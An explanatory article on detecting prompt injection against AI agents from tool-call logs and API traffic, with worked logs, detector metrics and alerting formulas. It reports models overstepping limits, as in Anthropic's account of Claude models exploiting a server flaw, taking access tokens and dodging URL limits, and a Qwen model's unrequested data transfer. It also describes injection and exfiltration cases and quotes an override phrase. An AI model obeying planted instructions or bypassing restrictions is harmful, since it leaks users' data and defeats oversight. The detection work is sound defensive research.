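# Detecting prompt injection from AI agents' request sequences and API traffic

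## Prompt injection and the requests an agent makes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools that can, for example, search the web, read mail, query a database or pay a bill. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. The agent already has the access the attacker wants, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. An agent can act on the outside world only by sending requests to other systems, usually through an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from another), and many of those systems keep records of these requests. Detection from request sequences and API traffic means searching those records for the point at which an agent stopped doing its user's work.

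### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent which invoices are due this week. The work then runs in a loop:

1. The agent software puts together one long text: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's question. It sends this text to the language model.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here it might be a mail search for the word "invoice".
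3. The software carries out the call by sending a request to the mail service. The model itself touches nothing outside.
4. The mail service returns the matching messages, and the software adds them to the text from step 1.
5. The model processes the longer text and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

A task may take one pass through this loop or hundreds. The ordered record of its calls and their results is called its trajectory. Many agents discover and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server lists its tools and describes each one in plain language. The agent software passes these descriptions to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server in a fixed message format. This format helps defenders because calls to very different services have the same structure in a log. The tool descriptions can also carry injected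 instructions, since they come from outside.

The attack in this example enters at step 4. Suppose one of the returned messages contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to forward the latest bank statements to an outside address. The user never sees it, but the software adds it to the text with everything else, and on the next pass the model may produce a call to the send-mail tool. That call is a hijacked step, an action that serves the injected instruction instead of the user's task.

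The model has no dependable way to recognise an injected line as data rather than an instruction, because it receives both in a single sequence of words and symbols. With a database, a programmer can send a command separately from a customer's name, and the database will never execute the name. Developers mark where a tool result begins and ends and train models to discount instructions inside it, but training only makes this behaviour more likely, and the software does not enforce it.

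Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to this mixing. They took 100 injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when given a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Plain text removes cues that a sentence was not meant for human readers, such as a comment tag or a style that hides the words. (The rate for full HTML was also 1.1%, but a fifth of those runs ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models, so the snapshot is the fairer comparison.) In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is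 not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chatbot or agent. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a tool result, without having to interact with the agent. A multi-agent prompt injection passes from one agent to another through messages, shared files or memory, so the agent that takes the harmful action may never have read the original content.

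### What one tool call leaves behind

The agent interacts with other systems at step 3. A single call, such as one to fetch a file from cloud storage, can leave up to five records, which security teams call telemetry.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Agent log | The tool, its inputs, its result and its place in the task |
| API gateway log | Which account called which service, when, and whether the call succeeded |
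| Cloud audit log | Which identity read or changed which cloud resource |
| DNS lookup | Which domain name the machine looked up before connecting |
| Network flow | The two endpoints of a connection, with the size, timing and direction of the traffic |

The agent log is the most detailed of the five sources and usually the only one that links a request to what the user asked for, but it depends on the agent software recording its activity accurately and completely. A network flow record contains none of the content, but the network equipment produces it whether or not the agent keeps a log. Joining the five sources takes substantial work, especially when different cloud providers hold them.

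### Watching actions as well as text

The obvious defence is to scan what the agent reads, but this is difficult because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports 22 injection techniques found on live web pages. One scam page carried 24 attempts at the same injection, using zero-size text, Cyrillic characters in place of Latin ones, encoded strings, text split across page elements and translations into several languages. The attacker evidently expected most of the attempts to fail and needed only one to work.

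Scanners also flag harmless text. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 study for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani points out that security writers explaining attacks quote the same phrases that mark real ones. A filter for "ignore previous instructions" therefore also flags many blog posts that explain the attack.

An injected instruction can do harm outside the conversation only if it causes the agent to make a request, such as sending an email, reading a file or making a payment. There are far fewer such actions than ways to word the instruction, and the organisation that runs the agent can list the ones it allows.

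An agent's requests can reveal an injection that doesn't show in the chat. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a test in which researchers at the security firm Check Point got ChatGPT to take instructions from a storage area shared by different customers' sessions. The agent fetched the victim's e-mail through a connected Gmail account and left it in the same storage for the attacker, while answering the victim's actual question as usual. Someone reading the chat would have noticed nothing, but a log of the agent's calls would have contained a mailbox read that the question did not require. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

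Even with better logging, this approach can miss an injection that changes only the wording of an answer, because it may cause no unusual request. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested a summariser without safeguards, and hidden text in an e-mail took over its output every time. The traffic in such a case can be the same as usual, since the agent still fetches the message and returns a summary. The harm comes later, when a person acts on that summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports an example from the security firm Barracuda, in which an invoice e-mail contained hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. If an employee then wires the money, the request comes from the employee's account and not from the agent.

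Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes another such case, a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site with hidden text claiming that the copy was the authoritative site. Zscaler asked 26 models to identify the trustworthy address. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. No model accepted it when the real site was available for comparison.

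### How to score a detector

Four numbers are common in tests of detectors, and all are calculated from a table of counts. The table below shows invented counts for a detector that checks 10,000 agent tasks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked tasks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless tasks | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
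- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 90 of 189, or 48%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.62.

For a given kind of traffic, precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, while recall and the false positive rate do not. If only 10 of the 10,000 tasks were hijacked, the same detector would catch 9 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so precision would drop to 8% and F1 to 0.15. Researchers often test on data in which a third or a half of the cases are attacks, and a high F1 on such a test is a poor guide to the number of false alarms on an ordinary working day.

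### How common injections are

It would help, then, to know how often working agents encounter real attacks, but the large published studies instead count the instructions present on web pages.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The team searched for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the remaining passages by hand. Much of what they found was pranks, guidance for summarising tools, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The attacks were crude, and the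 published example of attempted data theft was a site owner's experiment.

The ten live pages in Sewani's study are a similar mixture. One gives a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. Another contains a command to delete what looks like a backup directory, and a third contains a request for a secret API key. Two others contain requests for a poem about corn and the word "cows". Sewani presents all ten as one chain of attack that ends in a real action, but names no agent that carried out such an action. The companies' finds also overlap, so adding them together would count some twice. The PayPal page had already appeared in Unit 42's report in March, and Zscaler's list includes a payment scam from that report.

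The best counts come from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, on only 285 hosts. The site's own operator had put the text there in four out of five cases. The counts are a minimum because the search relied on known phrases and would miss disguised text and most languages other than English.

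For a traffic monitor, what these injections ask for matters more than how many there are. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387. Of these, 8,469 told the model to produce garbage, 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and 3,096 were meant to unmask bots (some had more than one aim). Only 157 contained destructive commands or similar, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Even if they worked, most would alter an answer without causing an outside request. However, 598 were honeypots, many of which ask a visiting agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. In a traffic log, an agent that complied might look much like one that was leaking data.

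Unit 42 found a larger share of destructive intent, 14.2%, in its telemetry. The difference is probably due more to where each team looked than to any change on the web.

Later evidence points to growing criminal interest. In July 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the security firm Proofpoint had seen indirect-injection tools for sale by subscription on closed forums. Another firm, Bitsight, followed 16 such forums from February to August. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67%, compared with 45% for AI topics in general, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). These figures measure only discussion. The phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October is closer to evidence of use, though the firm did not say how many people received the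 messages.

There is much less evidence that injections have worked. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it, but knew of no confirmed case in which that kind of attack had succeeded against a working review system. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money, and sent it to a criminal site that charged $3 for a fake software licence. The agent paid when it used 4 of the 26 models tested (two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had also received real payments, but these were larger than the $3 charge, so they may well have come from an earlier fraud.

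One theft that did succeed used a multi-agent injection. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a report in Russian, describes how an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok, xAI's assistant, decoded the message and repeated it in a public reply. Bankrbot, an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets, treated the reply as an order and moved about $200,000 in tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok's account. The developer later said that 80% had been returned. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its makers had not carried the block over into the latest version.

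## Request patterns that mark an injected workflow

Suppose a supplier e-mails a company about a late payment, and an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the message and draft a reply. The assistant can read mail, look up suppliers, open the company's shared files and make web requests. The table below is an invented log of a normal run, excluding requests to the language model.

| Time | Tool call | Destination | Sent | Received |
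|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read the supplier's e-mail | Mail service | 1 KB | 38 KB |
| 09:14:06 | Look up the supplier | Supplier database | 1 KB | 3 KB |
| 09:14:11 | Save a draft reply | Mail service | 4 KB | 1 KB |

Now suppose the e-mail also contains a hidden instruction to collect the company's contracts and upload them to a "document review" site.

| Time | Tool call | Destination | Sent | Received |
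|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read the supplier's e-mail | Mail service | 1 KB | 39 KB |
| 09:14:07 | List the shared files | File store | 1 KB | 22 KB |
| 09:14:11 | Search the files for "contract" | File store | 1 KB | 9 KB |
| 09:14:15 to 09:14:52 | Read 14 files | File store | 14 KB | 2,380 KB |
| 09:14:58 | Upload the files | docs-review.example | 2,390 KB | 1 KB |
| 09:15:04 | Save a draft reply | Mail service | 4 KB | 1 KB |

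The employee gets a draft either way and may notice only that the second took 53 seconds longer. A monitor could look for several differences in the logs, but each can also have a harmless cause.

### Outside content in, private data out

The theft required the three conditions that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data (here, files), exposure to untrusted content (an e-mail from outside) and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three is at risk, but this kind of theft fails if any one is missing. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, but not in a set of tools that a user has put together.

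Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it also covers damage inside the organisation, such as deleting records. Meta's example is a mail assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer could remove A by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C,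 the developer could require a person to check any message to an untrusted recipient. Meta warns that people may approve such requests without reading them.

A monitor can use the order of requests to look for an attack. Meta describes the attack as a path from A to B to C, so the log should contain an outside read, then a private read, then a message or a change. The agent log is the best place to look for this sequence. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) includes an example from the security firm PromptArmor, which showed that a web page with instructions in one-pixel type could make Google's Antigravity coding tool collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

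Harmless tasks often follow the same path. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the supplier a copy of its contract, the log would show an outside e-mail, then a private file, then an outgoing message. Searching for this order therefore flags the tasks in which theft was possible, which may be most of what a mail assistant does.

An injected workflow can also stay within a single service. Willison cites an MCP server for GitHub that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. An attacker's comment could tell the agent to copy private code into a published change. Every request would go to GitHub, so a record of destinations alone would look normal.

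### Four ways the steps can unfold

An agent may obey an injection at once, later, briefly or not at all. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, built a set of 12,536 trajectories that covers all four cases. The trajectories are synthetic: the language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, for agents that handle e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step has one of four labels:

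- **B** (benign): the step serves the user's task.
- **I** (injection point): the result of the step contains an injected instruction that the agent goes on to follow.
- **H** (hijacked): the action serves the injected instruction.
- **F** (failed injection): the result contains an injected instruction that the agent refuses.

In the table, a plus sign means "one or more steps". Every pattern starts with at least one harmless step, such as a mailbox search.

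| Pattern | Order of labels | Trajectories | What the supplier log would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B+ I H+ | 3,136 | After the e-mail, every call serves the attacker, and no draft appears |
| Partial hijack | B+ I, then one or two H, then B+ | 1,500 | The assistant lists and searches the files, then stops and drafts the reply |
| Delayed execution | B+ I B+ H B+ | 900 | The assistant looks up the supplier, uploads one file, then drafts the reply |
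| Resisted injection | B+ F B+ | 1,500 | The calls are the same as in a normal run |

The invented attack above fits none of these exactly, because its long hijack still ends with the draft the employee wanted. This is a gap in the data set, since an attacker has good reason to let the agent finish its work. In Check Point's test of ChatGPT, the user also got an ordinary answer.

When an agent resists an injection, its network records look the same as those of a normal run. Only the text of the e-mail and the model's stated reasoning differ. A monitor that checks only actions will correctly raise no alert, but the organisation will not learn of the attempt from it.

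Pinjari and Saint-Germain also trained a simple classifier that ignored the order of the steps. It used six features of each trajectory as a whole, including the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious phrases. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, but only 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of partial hijacks. It also flagged 18.7% of the trajectories in which the agent had resisted the injection. One or two bad calls can forward a mailbox while barely changing the totals for a task.

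In one trajectory from *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a bank customer who wants a loan asks about the fees. The fee lookup returns the price along with a fake policy that requires all applicants to send sensitive information to an outside address. The lookup is a normal call to a normal tool, and the outside address first appears in the agent's own requests one step later, when the agent registers it as a payee. Across the data set, the tools that most often brought in an injection all read something, such as a web page or an e-mail. The most frequent hijacked calls all changed or sent something, most often by running a command, forwarding an e-mail or filling in a form. A monitor with limited capacity should therefore start with calls that write or send, and then look back at what the agent read before them.

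### A new recipient or domain

Nobody at the company in the example had ever contacted docs-review.example. A new domain appears in the DNS lookup and in any gateway log that covers web requests. For e-mail, the recipient appears in the agent log or the mail server's log.

AgentDrift gives a rough idea of how well external addresses indicate an attack. An e-mail address counts as external if neither the address nor its domain belongs to the user or the user's contacts. The agent's calls contained such an address in 53.7% of attacked trajectories and 10.0% of benign ones. If these rates held for 10,000 real tasks, 10 of them hijacked, an alert on every external e-mail address would catch about 5 of the hijacked tasks and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. External web addresses were almost useless for detection because they appeared in 22.7% of attacked trajectories and 19.8% of benign ones.

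Real attacks may be harder to catch this way, because an attacker who wants an agent to cancel an order or change a figure doesn't need an outside address. Llama tended to turn every kind of attack, including those meant to delete or corrupt something, into forwarding data to an outsider, and it used the same invented domain in 28.9% of the injected texts. Even so, 20.4% of the attacked trajectories had no external recipient, no external web address and none of 26 suspicious phrases.

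A new destination can have an obvious harmless cause, such as a new supplier. Agents also find new destinations by themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes findings by the security company Glow Labs at more than 300 organisations. Developers had asked coding agents for proof that a visual fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some published the screenshots in public repositories instead. The images included customer billing records.

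At one manufacturer, the agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account, and the security team did not notice. The DNS log would have been little help, since developers contact GitHub all day. To detect the new repository, a monitor needs to record first use by account or repository as well as by domain.

### Listing, credentials and refusals

In the normal run, the assistant opens one e-mail and one supplier record, but in the injected run it lists and searches the shared files. An attacker often doesn't know what a stranger's agent can reach, and may need the agent to find out first. The agent log records these calls, and so does the cloud audit log if the organisation has set it to record reads as well as changes.

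Many agents list tools or files as part of their normal work. Agent software usually requests an MCP server's tool list when it connects, and a coding agent may list a project's files before changing one. A full listing is therefore more suspicious when an agent is partway through summarizing email than at the start of a coding session.

A change of credential is another sign of an injected workflow. Suppose the assistant's account can't open the contracts in the file store, but a setup file in another folder contains an administrator's key. If the assistant uses that key, the cloud audit log will show the administrator's identity reading the contracts seconds after the assistant's account failed to. No further error appears, because the key is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which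 actions are authorised. However, an approved workflow may also switch to a more privileged account for one step, and software routinely replaces credentials that are about to expire.

Refusals matter most when the agent gets around them. In an API gateway log, this appears as one or more "access denied" responses followed by a success through another tool, account or address. If the web tool blocked the upload to docs-review.example, the assistant might try to e-mail the files instead. One refusal is weak evidence of injection, because permissions are often wrong and developers build agents to try something else after an error. The sequence is more suspicious if the second route reaches the same data or outside recipient that the refusal blocked.

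### Volume, and an attack that needed very little

The injected run sent 2,390 KB to an outside site while answering a 39 KB e-mail. In the normal run, the assistant sent 6 KB in total, and no file left the company. Security teams call traffic that leaves an organisation's systems egress, and network flow records show its size even when it is encrypted. A large upload may be what the user asked for, such as a folder of invoices for an auditor, so whether the amount is suspicious depends on the task, and choosing a threshold is a separate statistical problem.

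A password takes up only a few bytes, however, and an attacker can hide it in a single web address. Aim Labs, a research team at the company Aim Security, demonstrated this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked:

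1. The attacker sent the employee an e-mail with instructions that seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The e-mail repeated its instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it along with internal material.
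3. The model followed the instructions, took the most sensitive information it had and wrote it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed links in one form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved domains, so the attacker used a Microsoft Teams address on that list. The Teams service then fetched a second address, contained in the first, and so delivered the secret to the attacker's server.

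From the employee's side, the leak was one image request to a Microsoft domain. It needed no upload tool, new credential or unfamiliar domain, and the employee did not have to click anything. The trifecta still occurred in order, but Copilot retrieved mail and documents for almost every question. The clearest trace was the full URL, which contained another URL and the stolen text, but DNS logs and flow records do not include full URLs. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

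Other products can leak data in a similar way. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes PromptArmor's test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through chat apps such as Telegram. An injection made the agent write a link to the attacker's domain with private data in the URL. The chat app then requested the link to generate a preview. A monitor that followed only the agent's own tool calls would have missed this request because the chat app made it.

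### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In December 2026, error messages from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider, contained instructions to AI agents. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using the company's official command-line tool to query servers, databases and bills. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some calls began to fail after about an hour and returned 7,153 bytes of text written for an agent. The text contained a reply address and a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the developer's e-mail address from the Git version-control settings, and the agent's model, task, operating instructions and tools. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

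The developer then tested where the text came from. A separate program received it over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, so tampering along the way was unlikely. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？* adds that the response depended on the User-Agent, the text a program sends to identify itself. Any program that sent the official tool's exact User-Agent got the prompt, but slightly changing the version number restored normal responses. These tests were run on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

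Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of calls, and said it would no longer use prompts for this purpose. That explanation is incomplete, because a single request with the right User-Agent also received the text. The company also had a more ordinary way to recognise agents, a setting described on its documentation page *AI Mode* that marks each request as coming from an agent.

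If an agent had complied, its log would have contained a failed query, then reads of environment variables, Git settings and configuration files, and then a submission to the address in the prompt. Those steps would have been hijacked because they did nothing for the developer's task, even though the instructions came from a company the developer was paying. Replies from a trusted provider's API are also outside content, and a monitor that counts only e-mail and web pages would miss where this sequence began.

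### The same traces without an attacker

An agent can produce most of these signatures without a prompt injection. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of these actions as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

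In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, spotted a security flaw in that code and ran its calculations by sending commands to the server. A log of the run would contain an error, a search through files and a new route to the goal. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then queried the map's server directly. In a log, this would look like a change of credential. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used link-shortening services to get around the limit.

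Some of these actions also changed things outside the company. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that an unreleased model submitted a government form on the real site after it could not open a practice version.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the settings on the machine and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files. A monitor that learns what is normal from an agent's own history could therefore come to accept such reads.

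The AI company Cohere found a trace that looks even more like an injection. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere asked a Qwen model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model surveyed its host machine and then tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, which the task did not require. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Outside researchers thought a habit from training was more likely than espionage, and Cohere could not establish the cause. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts in that time.

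A reviewer that reads the text alongside the actions can still mistake a harmless workflow for an injected one. AgentDrift includes 1,500 harmless trajectories designed to look suspicious, such as one in which a message asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama review them, it rejected 1,494, typically because they contained suspicious content. A manual audit of a sample found that Llama had rejected trajectories that were correctly labeled harmless.

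To establish that an injection caused an anomaly, an investigator has to find the injected instruction. One way is to search the earlier tool results for the destination of the suspicious call. In the loan example, this search leads to the fee lookup. In Glow Labs' reproduction of the screenshot leak, it would probably find nothing, because the agent decided on its own to create the public repository. A match is not proof, since a genuine supplier may include an address to which the employee wants to send a file. The check also requires a log that keeps the results of tool calls, not just their names and times.

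## Measuring rises in API activity and setting alert thresholds

The assistant that followed the supplier's hidden instructions made 19 tool calls in about a minute, compared with three calls in the normal run. A monitor can detect that rise without reading the e-mail if it has a baseline for the assistant's usual number of calls. Choosing an alert threshold is harder, because harmless work also produces sudden bursts of calls and hijacked tasks are rare.

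### What to count

A monitor should keep separate counts for each agent identity (the account an agent works under) and each type of task, such as answering suppliers or reviewing code.

| Count | What a rise may mean | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | Bulk reading or copying | A large task |
| Distinct tools | A search for a way to reach data | An unusually varied task |
| Distinct destinations | Data going to an attacker's site | Web research |
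| Bytes sent out | An upload of stolen files | A transfer the user asked for |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Extra steps for the attacker | Retries, or a change of model |
| Permission errors (401, 403) | Attempts to open forbidden data | An expired key |
| Server errors (500 and above) | Malformed or probing requests | An outage |

A 401 response means the service did not accept the caller's credentials. A 403 means the service refused the request, usually because the account lacks permission.

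Detection also depends on which calls are counted. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* describes an Amazon cloud feature that learns normal rates of API calls and errors from past records, then reports departures from them. AWS extended the feature to data access in November 2025, so it can now report, for example, a surge in file deletions (AWS, 2025). But according to AWS, the call-rate measure counts only write calls, so it would miss an agent that read 14 contracts.

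### Why normal counts vary so much

An agent makes no tool calls while it waits for the model, then may make several at once. The number depends on the model. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06 calls per turn and Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80, while some other models averaged at least four.

The same agent can also behave differently on the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that the most expensive run generally used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. In costly runs, the agent often viewed and edited the same file repeatedly. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results to save money instead raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns looking for what was missing. In a log, those extra turns would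 appear as an unexplained rise in activity.

A new model or setting can shift the whole baseline. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that reasoning made up 46% to 68% of the output from a version of Google's Gemma model that reasons before it answers. In a version without this step, tool calls made up 88% to 98% of the output.

Agents use some tools so rarely that there is almost no history to compare new calls with. Four tools accounted for 92% of the calls that *GenericAgent* (2026) recorded from the coding agent Claude Code, although dozens were available. If an agent normally uses a tool twice a month, one extra call in a month is a 50% rise.

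A single baseline for a whole company hides most of this variation. Suppose a company has equal numbers of coding agents, which average 40 calls a minute, and mail assistants, which average three. The combined average is 21.5, so a hijacked mail assistant making 19 calls a minute would appear slightly less active than normal.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a monitor that detects failures such as loops and abandoned goals, not injections. When the monitor applied a baseline from agents running Qwen2.5 7B to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a baseline from the Llama agents' own runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

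### Formulas for detecting a rise

The simplest method compares one count with the agent's history. An ordinary z-score is the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, but an extreme value inflates both. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 3 would never catch anything. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, use the median instead of the mean. In place of the standard deviation they use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

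M = 0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD

The factor 0.6745 makes M comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating any value of M above 3.5 or below −3.5.

Suppose the mail assistant's last ten tasks took 3, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 6, 4, 5 and 4 calls. The median is 4 and the MAD is 1, so the hijacked run's 19 calls give a score of 10.1. Any run of ten or more calls would trigger an alert.

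The median and the MAD stay reasonable even if almost half of the history is wrong, so a few undetected attacks in the baseline have little effect on them. But if an agent didn't use a tool on most days, both the median and the MAD are zero, and the formula fails. The rule is also meant for data in which high and low values are about equally common. Some harmless tasks use far more tokens than most, and the rule will flag many of them unless the analyst first transforms the data, for example by taking logarithms.

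A monitor that watches an agent minute by minute can smooth out short bursts with an exponentially weighted moving average:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the count in minute t, zₜ is the new average, and λ is the weight of the latest count, between 0 and 1. The average starts at the normal mean. The alarm goes off when the average passes mean + Lσ√(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), where σ is the normal standard deviation and a larger L means fewer alarms.

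The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they matter:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − mean − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The sum never falls below zero, so a quiet hour doesn't offset a later rise in calls. For example, an agent might average 10 calls a minute, with k set to 2.5 and an alarm that goes off when the sum passes 10.

| Minute | Calls | Calls − 12.5 | Sum |
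|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.5 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth minute. A fixed limit of 20 calls a minute would never go off.

Whether 10 is a sensible alarm level depends on how much the counts normally vary. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of a textbook on industrial quality control, sets k to half the rise the user wants to catch and often sets the alarm level at five standard deviations. If this agent's standard deviation is 5, the alarm level should be 25. The alarm would go off in the seventh minute if the agent continued at 17 calls a minute. At a level of 10, normal traffic would cause a false alarm about every 40 minutes.

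The textbook gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Rise in the mean | Fixed limit at 3σ | Moving average (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A fixed limit detects large rises slightly sooner than CUSUM or the moving average but small rises much later, so it makes sense to run it alongside one of them.

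These figures are for charts that detect both rises and falls. A CUSUM that detects only rises gives about one false alarm every 930 readings, so a company that checked six counts every minute for each of 200 agents would get about 1,900 false alarms a day. The real number could be much higher, because the calculation assumes independent, normally distributed readings and an exactly known baseline. Agents' counts are neither independent nor normally distributed, and an estimated standard deviation is too small about half the time, which makes the limits too tight.

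Dubey's monitor applies CUSUM to real agents by predicting each step from the steps before it and adding up the prediction errors. It keeps a separate sum for each kind of measurement and uses the largest, since an average could hide a rise in one of them. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). It did much worse on a public collection of trajectories from other agents, catching 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. Most of those failures ended within three steps, too soon for the sums to build up.

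### Rules that vendors publish

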